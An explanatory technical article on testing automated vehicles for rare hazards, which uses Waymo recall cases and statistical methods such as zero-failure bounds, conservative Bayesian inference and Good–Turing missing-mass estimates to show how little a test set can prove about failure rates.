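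Waymo calls such a configuration "exceptionally rare" without giving a rate. That is plausible, since its vehicles had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall. The two collisions happened within minutes of each other and involved the same tow truck. They suggest that the failure was repeatable, as one would expect from vehicles running the same software, but they are little evidence of how often such a truck appears.

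A perception test could easily have missed this fault, because the software might have labelled and located the pickup correctly in every frame. A test that compared predicted and actual paths over whole encounters could have exposed it, if those encounters included a vehicle towed at an angle. Engineers could have staged such an encounter on a closed course. Of the five cases, this is the most convincing example of a gap in test data, though the report does not describe Waymo's tests.

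Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The report gives 7 February 2023 as the date Waymo's safety board decided to file the recall, but the year should clearly be 2024, since the collisions happened ten months after the date given.

### Utility poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, another Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024) gives the speed as 8 mph and notes that the pole stood at street level behind yellow lines rather than on a kerb.

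According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole was inside the road boundary, and the map showed no hard road edge separating it from the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
- It lay in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

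The report does not define the damage score, which is presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the software detected the pole but misjudged how harmful a collision with it would be.

Poles are common, but poles inside the road boundary with no hard edge around them are less so. Waymo could have searched its map for them without recording any more driving. It could also have tested the damage scores of many ordinary poles. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and the remedy changed both the software and the map. It is unclear from the published record whether the software gave too low a damage score to poles in general or only to unusual ones like this. An error on poles in general should have shown up in ordinary test data, whereas an error on a few unusual poles could mean that the test data lacked such poles.

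Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, provides even less evidence. It covers 1,212 vehicles with the older software and 16 collisions. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions, which happened between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, which happened between 28 February and 11 December 2024. None caused an injury.

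Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how its system responded. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether perception or planning failed, or whether the same one failed for a thin chain as for a solid gate. The report also does not give the number of barriers the vehicles avoided.

A chain across a driveway may be rare in any one vehicle's recordings. But when NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 May 2024, Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was updating its software. Any shortage of barriers in the test data after that would have been a failure to learn from known collisions. Grouping collisions and near misses by type of obstacle could have revealed the pattern, and scoring detection and response separately could have shown which was at fault.

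The update reached the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last listed collision happened during that period, and the report does not identify which software that vehicle was running.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What was rare | What failed | Evidence that could have found it earlier | Gap in test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Little, since crossing traffic is common | Detection of the trailer; no block on using Autopilot on such roads | The known limit on crossing traffic, compared with where drivers could use Autopilot | Yes, but a known one; more testing was not the remedy |
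| Cruise, 2023 | Another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane | Tracking, anticipation, braking time and the decision to move again | Recordings of fallen or hidden people; a closed-course test of behaviour after impact | Possibly for tracking; not for the decision to move |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, partly in another lane | Motion prediction | Encounters with oddly towed vehicles, scored on predicted path | Probably |
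| Utility pole, 2024 | A pole in the drivable area with no mapped edge | Damage score and map | A map search; damage scores for many poles | Undecided |
| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Perhaps some kinds of barrier | Detection or response | Collision records grouped by obstacle; separate scores for detection and response | Undecided at first; a known problem by May 2024 |

### Two opposite errors

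It is a mistake to call every failure a corner case, because that makes a failure look like bad luck even when it came from a common hazard, a known limit or a poor design rule. Koopman quotes Cruise staff doing something similar when they described tracking the pedestrian through the first collision as an "insane hypothetical". Even if that collision was unusual, the car should not have driven on without knowing where she was. Stopped school buses, the hazard in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), are not rare.

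Almost any crash sounds rare if the description is detailed enough. Nobody would expect many test recordings of a wooden pole behind yellow lines in a Phoenix alley. "A fixed object in the drivable area that the map does not mark off" is a much larger class, and it describes what the software handled badly. The reviewer should describe the hazard only by the features that caused the failure. But "an unexpected object" would be too broad, because testers would not know which recordings to collect.

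The opposite error is never treating a failure as a corner case. Every crash has an immediate technical cause, so a reviewer can always record a bug, confirm the fix and close the file. Waymo began installing its fix for the towed pickup nine days after the collisions. If the review stops at the fix, nobody asks which other towed loads the test data lacked, such as a trailer swinging out of line or a car on a dolly. The fix may handle those as well, but a test on the original pickup cannot show that it does.

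## Calculating what a test set shows about failure rates

If engineers stage the towed-pickup encounter once with corrected software and the vehicle avoids the pickup, that one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives the bound for any number of encounters without a failure.

### The bound from zero failures

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails in one encounter. If the encounters are independent and *p* is the same for all of them, the probability that the system gets through *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

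(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Once *n* is above about 30, the result is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Three hundred encounters without a failure give a bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

The 95% means that if testers applied this method to many systems, at least 95% of their bounds would lie at or above the systems' true failure rates. The probability that this system's rate lies below its bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test, which the formula ignores.

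A higher confidence level gives a looser bound, about 4.6/*n* at 99% compared with 3/*n* at 95%, so a bound is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

### When the system fails a few times

If the system fails *k* times, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time. There is no simple formula for this bound, but any statistics package can compute it. For large *n*, it is approximately a number that depends only on *k*, divided by *n*.

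| Misses in 30,000 encounters | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound | Bound for any large *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.0/*n* |
| 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 4.7/*n* |
| 2 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 6.3/*n* |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 7.8/*n* |
| 5 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 10.5/*n* |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 17.0/*n* |

After one miss, a developer who still wants to claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,000 encounters in total with no second miss. The observed rate and the bound get proportionally closer as misses accumulate, so a test with ten misses gives a proportionally more precise estimate than a test with none, even though the estimated failure rate is higher.

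### Three people with bicycles and no wheelchair users

The invented pedestrian detector's 30,000 clean encounters included three people pushing bicycles and no wheelchair users. The three claims a developer might want to make have very different support:

| Claim about | Clean encounters | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on average | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People pushing bicycles | 3 | 63% |
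| Wheelchair users | 0 | None (100%) |

The bound on the average failure rate does not usefully limit the rate for rare groups. People pushing bicycles, for example, made up only 1 in 10,000 of these encounters, so they hardly affect the average.

The developer would need 29 failure-free encounters with people pushing bicycles to lower the bound for that group to 10%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, ordinary driving would take about 3 million pedestrian encounters to produce 299 people pushing bicycles. Searching old recordings or staging encounters would be much quicker, but the bound would then apply only to the kinds of encounters the developer found or staged. A hired actor crossing a dry test track in daylight is a poor substitute for someone crossing at night.

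The absence of wheelchair users is not surprising. If a group makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, the probability that a random test set of 30,000 contains none of its members is (1 − 0.00001)^30,000, or about 74%. The developer would need roughly 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single encounter without a failure would then give, at 95% confidence, an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate for that group.

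The test set contains no wheelchair users, so by the same formula they probably make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters on the sampled streets. The detector's miss rate for them could still be anything. This calculation also works only for a group that somebody thought to count. Estimating the total probability of kinds of encounter nobody has thought of takes a different method.

### Frames from the same clip

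All these bounds assume independent observations, which the frames of a single encounter are not.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that comes in clusters. If each cluster has *m* observations, and the correlation between the outcomes of any two observations in a cluster is *ρ*, then:

effective sample size = total observations / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames from 20 clips of 50 frames each, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames in the same clip. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.9, or 45.1, so the frames are worth about 22 independent ones. If the detector missed nothing, a tester who treated all 1,000 frames as independent would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.3%, but the evidence supports a bound of about 13%. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 frames are worth only about 170 independent ones.

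The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average but only approximate when used in a zero-failure bound. It also needs a value for *ρ*, the correlation between misses, which can't be estimated from a test with no misses. A tester can use a value from an earlier version that did miss people, or assume the worst and count each clip as one observation. In this example, the worst case gives 20 observations and a bound of 14%, which hardly changes the result.

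Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of the problem, but encounters from one drive still share the weather, the light and the state of the sensors. If the 30,000 encounters came from 1,000 drives of 30 encounters each, a correlation of only 0.05 between encounters in the same drive would make them equivalent to about 12,000 independent encounters. The bound would loosen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,100.

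### Choosing a version on the same test set

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Any one version has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the versions fail on different encounters, the chance that at least one has no misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer who tests all 20 and reports one with no misses will therefore often claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for a detector whose true rate is no lower than that. In practice, versions of one model share many failures, so the bias is smaller, but it still makes the detector look better than it is.

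The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, the bound becomes about 6/*n*, or 1 in 5,000 here. The correction still works if engineers revise the detector after each failed attempt, as long as they set the maximum number of attempts beforehand and learn only whether the detector passed each test. If they look at the pedestrians it missed and change the software accordingly, no simple correction applies, and they need new encounters.

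A developer who reports separate bounds for many groups needs to make the same allowance. Among fifty bounds at 95% confidence, two or three may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all fifty are correct, the developer needs to set each one at about 6.9/*n*.

### Rates per frame, per encounter and per mile

Two detectors can have the same miss rate per frame even though one is far more dangerous. Suppose each pedestrian appears in 60 frames. One detector misses 1% of frames at random, so the chance that it misses someone in all 60 is practically zero. The other also misses 1% of frames, but it detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the hundredth.

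Even a rate per encounter depends on what counts as a miss. A system that detects a pedestrian only in the last two frames before impact succeeds if the rule requires any detection, but fails if the rule requires detection in time to brake.

Converting a miss rate to miles requires the number of encounters per mile. At five pedestrians per mile, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 means one missed pedestrian every 2,000 miles. On roads with one pedestrian every ten miles, the same miss rate means one every 100,000 miles. Neither figure is a crash rate, since most pedestrians a vehicle passes are not in its path, and other parts of the system may prevent a collision with those who are.

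An average over miles or hours can also hide where the risk lies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest stating the requirement for flight-control software per flight instead of per hour, because its safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. Similarly, a driving system can lower its failure rate per mile by covering many quiet motorway miles, without getting better at handling crossings.

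### Why very low failure rates are so hard to demonstrate

Engineers faced these limits with aircraft and nuclear plants long before automated driving. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. That implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

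Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 mph. Demonstrating a rate that low is thousands of times easier than demonstrating the rate required of aircraft, but it is still expensive.

One apparent shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined is to extrapolate from debugging. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time.

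Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was about 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Software can therefore have a long tail of rare faults, much like the long tail of rare hazards on the road. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who fixes the cause of a miss cannot simply keep counting the old encounters as clean.

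The other shortcut is redundancy. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. A developer could then support that rate by testing each sensor separately, with far less data than a direct test of the pair would need.

Butler and Finelli considered the equivalent argument for separately written versions of a program and found that it depends on the versions failing independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions each processed a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder for every version. Similarly, a person partly hidden behind a parked van is hard for both a camera and a lidar on the same roof to detect.

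Testing whether software versions fail independently does not avoid the problem. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a developer has to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

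Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a system is to run for a further time *t* without failing, given that it has already run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, this probability is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. On this reasoning, after 30,000 encounters without a miss, the detector has about an even chance of missing at least one person in the next 30,000.

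In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two writers object to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They add that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt then shifts to whether one can trust the test equipment and the oracle, which decides what counts as a correct answer.

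In a perception test, the labels are the oracle. If the labelling process and the detector both missed a pedestrian, that miss is not counted. For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even a few such omissions in 30,000 encounters would matter.

### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind for automated vehicles is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report applies the zero-failure bound to miles instead of encounters. A fleet must drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is at most the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

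The same calculation gives 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are far more common than deaths with human drivers. At a confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the figure for deaths would fall to about 64 million miles.

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that a vehicle is probably no worse than a human driver, though people often quote that figure as the distance needed to prove that it is safer. If the vehicles are in fact 20% safer and some deaths occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

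The 275 million miles also depend on several assumptions:

- Every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. A hundred miles of empty motorway count as much as a hundred miles of city streets.
- The vehicle does not change. In practice, developers update the software during testing.
- The test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive in use.
- The human rate is known exactly. In fact it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also includes motorcyclists, whose rate is about 20 times the average, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

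The choice of benchmark can change the answer considerably. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis, which had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in 2015 over an estimated 941 million miles. Matching that record with 95% confidence would take 401 million miles without such a crash, even though the category includes serious injuries as well as deaths. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises comparisons between vehicles in low-risk conditions and human averages that include high-risk ones, and warns that a good overall rate can coexist with concentrations of risk, for instance if risk moves from one group of people to another.

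### Adding what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A developer will usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, simulation and tests of individual parts, which can be included using Bayesian statistics. The assessor states a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare or absent, the arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result.

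In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal". The method then reports the least favourable result given by any distribution consistent with that statement. Bishop, Strigini and others developed it for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to automated vehicles, including those that have had failures.

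In their example the developer's goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and the claim to test is only that the vehicle is no worse than a human driver. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal *ε*, and let *b* be the rate in the claim. If no deaths occur, the worst case puts the favourable belief exactly at *ε* and all the remaining doubt just above *b*, where a clean record does least to remove it. After *n* clean miles:

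odds that the claim is true = *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *ε*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to raise the starting odds to that level.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Starting odds | Factor the miles must supply | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |

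Zhao and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the formula. An assessor who thinks the vehicle has an even chance of meeting the goal needs almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong prior evidence cuts that distance by three quarters, and weak prior evidence increases it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the method for similar reasons, noting that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

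The conclusion then depends on the source of the 90%, which must be evidence other than the test miles, or the assessor will count the same evidence twice. The goal is also very demanding, since showing by driving alone that one vehicle had met it would take about 27 billion death-free miles.

A developer's past projects also provide only limited evidence that its next system will meet the goal. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* projects justify a probability of only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed. To reach 90%, a developer would need to know that eight comparable systems had all met the goal.

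Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable for some failures. But if the subsystem relies on the main perception software to detect people in the road, it will fail whenever that software does, and verifying the stopping logic gives no confidence that the vehicle will stop for unusual pedestrians.

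With this method, if the only prior evidence concerns the goal, no amount of later failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than the goal.

Under the same rules, a death during testing greatly increases the mileage required. With one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that no vehicle can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, a vehicle that meets its goal has a rate at that floor, where even one death would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet its goal. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles. An assessor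 should therefore justify the floor as carefully as the 90%.

Software updates raise a related question, because the old version drove the death-free miles. Suppose version A has driven 69 million of them and satisfied the claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs about 19 million further death-free miles. At 80% confidence, B needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about A and supports B only through the weaker comparison. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a vehicle that moves to a new city.

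### The worst case depends on the claim

A prior that is pessimistic for one claim can be optimistic for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst-case probability that software will handle its next *m* tasks without failing. Their solution accounts for past failures and for prior beliefs about several ranges of failure rate.

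Suppose other evidence, such as plentiful training data and staged tests, justifies 90% confidence that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people pushing bicycles. If it then detects all three such people in the test set, the worst-case confidence that its miss rate is below 10% rises only from 90% to 92.5%. The worst-case probability that it will detect the next person pushing a bicycle rises much more, from 90% to 98.8%.

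This is because, before the test, the remaining 10% of belief could be assigned to a detector that misses everyone. Three detections rule that out. The worst case is then a miss rate of about 26%, which is high enough to matter but low enough that three detections in a row would not be surprising.

An assessor who reused the worst-case prior from the 10% bound would put the chance of missing the next person at 0.8%, but the true worst case is 1.2%. There are no encounters with wheelchair users, so both figures for them stay at the assessor's starting 90%, and even that holds only if the other evidence justifies 90% for wheelchair users too.

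These calculations still assume that encounters are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao, who used a model in which one outcome can affect the next and found that even small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results.

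## Estimating how much the test set never saw

How much safer a vehicle becomes once engineers fix the failures they found depends on how many kinds of failure exist, which a bound on the failure rate does not show. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two systems that both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each arriving once every 100 million miles, and the second can meet 100,000 kinds, each arriving once every 100 billion miles. Each system drives a billion test miles and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers fix every kind they see.

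The 100-kind system meets each kind about ten times. The chance that a given kind never appears is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers almost certainly find all 100. In the 100,000-kind system, each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing. The engineers fix about 995 kinds, which leaves more than 99,000. The system still encounters a hazard of a kind it never met in testing every 1.01 million miles.

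If real driving resembles the 100,000-kind system, a developer cannot make a vehicle safe enough just by driving, failing and fixing. Koopman's claim is conditional, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the summary of his position paper, says that a heavy tail of surprises "could" defeat that process.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

A developer does not know beforehand which of these systems it has, but the test record contains a clue. In the 100-kind system nearly every kind appears several times, and in the 100,000-kind system nearly every kind appears once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, uses this clue to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next event is of a kind never yet observed:

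missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

To see why this works, suppose we remove one event from the record at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of events whose kind appeared once is therefore the share that would have been new given all the others, and the next event should be new about as often.

| Surprises the system can meet | Kinds seen in 1,000 surprises | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass | Miles per surprise after the fixes |
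|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds, equally common | 100 | 0 | Near 0 | Almost no surprises left |
| 100,000 kinds, equally common | 995 | 990 | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 100,000 kinds, very unequal | About 620 | About 540 | 54% | 1.9 million |

The first two rows are Koopman's systems. The last row is an invented case in which the second most common kind arrives half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. In that case testing helps, but slowly. After ten billion miles of testing, the missing mass would still be about 35%, or one surprise every 2.9 million miles.

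Engineers have to keep counting a kind after they fix it. If they record only failures, a fixed kind never appears again, and every kind in the 100-kind system looks as if it occurred only once. The estimate would then be 100%, although the true missing mass is close to zero.

The same record can also look good or bad depending on which events go in the denominator. In the 100,000-kind system, the 990 kinds seen once make up 99% of the surprises, but only about one in a million of all encounters if the vehicle has one encounter of any sort per mile. A developer could truthfully write that its testing covers 99.9999% of encounters, or that 99% of future surprises will be of kinds that never appeared in testing.

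The same method applies to the invented pedestrian detector with 30,000 clean encounters. Suppose reviewers sort the pedestrians by kind and find 12 kinds that appear once, such as a person on crutches or someone carrying a ladder. The missing mass is about 12/30,000, or 1 in 2,500. At five pedestrians per mile, the vehicle would meet a pedestrian of an unseen kind about every 500 miles. Wheelchair users may be one of the unseen kinds. The estimate covers only how often such people appear, and the detector might recognise most of them.

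The estimate is accurate enough to separate the three rows of the table. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error, averaged over repeated samples, between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n* for *n* events. For 1,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most 2.5 percentage points. For 30,000 encounters it is at most 0.45 points, still 45 times a missing mass of 1 in 10,000. The error is usually smaller when few kinds remain unseen, but nobody can guarantee this for every distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can estimate the missing mass reliably, relative to its size, without assumptions about how common the kinds are.

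Some kinds of surprise may be missing from the record even when the estimate is zero. A developer can bound the missing mass by listing the kinds in the early part of the record and counting how often the later part adds to the list. If the last 300 surprises bring no new kind, the zero-failure bound applies with "new kind" in place of "failure", and the missing mass before those 300 was below 1% at 95% confidence.

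### Discovery curves and software testing

A discovery curve plots the number of different kinds found against the number of events observed. Its slope at any point is the missing mass. For the 100-kind system, the curve reaches about 63 kinds after 100 surprises and 99 after 500, then flattens. For the 100,000-kind system, it is still almost a straight line after 1,000 surprises.

Ecologists use such curves to study how many species live in a forest, given a sample of the animals there. One of their estimators, Chao1, uses the number of kinds seen once (*f*₁) and twice (*f*₂):

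total kinds ≈ kinds seen + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

In Koopman's larger system, 995 kinds were seen, 990 of them once and 5 twice. From these counts, Chao1 estimates about 99,000 kinds, close to the true 100,000. But the estimate depends heavily on the five kinds seen twice. Three such kinds would give about 165,000 and eight would give about 61,000, and either could easily happen by chance. When some kinds are more common than others, Chao1 tends to give a lower bound. The missing mass estimate is more stable, and it matters more for safety because it measures how often the vehicle will meet something new.

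Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these estimators to fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each path that an input takes through the program as a species. In one experiment, a popular fuzzer called AFL tested an image-reading program for a week:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Estimated missing mass | Estimated share of paths found |
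|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

After a week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths without crashing the program. Böhme argues that the missing mass is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability, provided the test tools would detect one. The limit applies only to inputs that AFL can generate.

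The experiment also shows why the time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how much remains unseen. At 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path about 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, the gap was 31 seconds, although new paths had become about nine times rarer. *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) suggests tracking how often a test fleet meets new edge cases, and warns that a million miles without one means only that further searching has become expensive. Böhme's result supports that warning and is a reason to calculate the missing mass as well.

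The estimates were less reliable early on. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths, well above the later 5,408. In a related test of how much of the program's code AFL would reach, the forecast at 15 minutes was 71.7%, while the true figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes this underestimate to AFL's adaptive sampling, in which earlier results influence which inputs it generates next. Developers also sample adaptively when they send vehicles to difficult places or search logs for odd scenes. A missing mass calculated from such data applies to the search rather than to ordinary driving.

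### Applying the method to driving data

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked when a developer can stop collecting types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every type at least once. To allow for an undiscovered type, they added an imaginary one with a chosen probability and simulated how many draws it took to see it and all the others.

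For an imaginary type with a probability of 1 in 1,000, three of the four distributions needed about 3,000 samples at 95% confidence. For 1 in 100,000, they needed about 330,000. These numbers are roughly three divided by the probability, as in the zero-failure bound. The fourth distribution contained known types as rare as 1 in 10,000, and it needed 46,007 samples even when the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000.

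The rule fails any dataset that contains a type seen only once or twice. A known type that appears once has an estimated probability of one over the number of samples, so seeing it again with 95% confidence would take about three times as many samples. This strictness is sensible, since such types are also evidence of unseen ones. However, three of the four distributions were fictional, and the only one from real data had six types that researchers had defined by hand.

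Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same rule to highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic that researchers filmed from drones. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories. With an imaginary category of probability 1 in 1,000, the data needed for completeness rose sharply with the number of categories:

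| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 training scenes, which by this rule was more than enough for 64 categories but only about a third of what 128 would need. They found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. They call their figures approximate because an exact answer would have needed far more simulation runs than they could carry out. They also balanced the data to make lane changes about as common as staying in lane, so the category frequencies are not those of a real motorway.

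The scenes in highD contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. Even a complete set of these scene categories would not include fallen cargo, fog or pedestrians.

### Coverage measured against a list

Many developers instead write a list of situations and report how much of it they have tested. The list often comes from the ODD, with attributes such as weather, lighting and road type. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines such a measure. It pairs every tag, such as "truck" or "vehicle to the left", with every scenario category, counts the examples of each pair up to a chosen number, and divides the total by the maximum possible.

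In highD, De Gelder and colleagues used 18 tags and 10 scenario categories, which make 180 pairs. Every pair had at least 10 examples, so coverage at that level was 100%. Yet only about 75% of the moments in the data belonged to any of the ten categories. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything the categories described. They note that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the 75% to 100%. That would be a reasonable change, but it would raise the score without any new driving data.

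Pairs of attributes are manageable, but the number of full combinations grows very quickly. Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with five possible values each:

| What the tests must include | Combinations | Fewest tests that could include them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of each attribute | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values from two attributes | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every set of values from four attributes | 131,250 | 625 |
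| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

One test can include many pairs, which is why so few tests could include them all, though in practice covering every pair usually takes more than the minimum number of tests. An eleventh attribute would multiply the last row by five. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that exhaustive testing is infeasible and that developers need a coverage criterion that everyone involved accepts.

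Testing all pairs works well for finding faults that two conditions cause together. One survey respondent wanted a test in which a black animal crosses in front of a fast vehicle in heavy fog at night. Testing all pairs might not include this case, because it combines at least four conditions. Many full combinations are impossible or irrelevant, such as heavy snow in a heatwave, so the percentage tested is hard to interpret unless the developer explains which combinations it removed and why.

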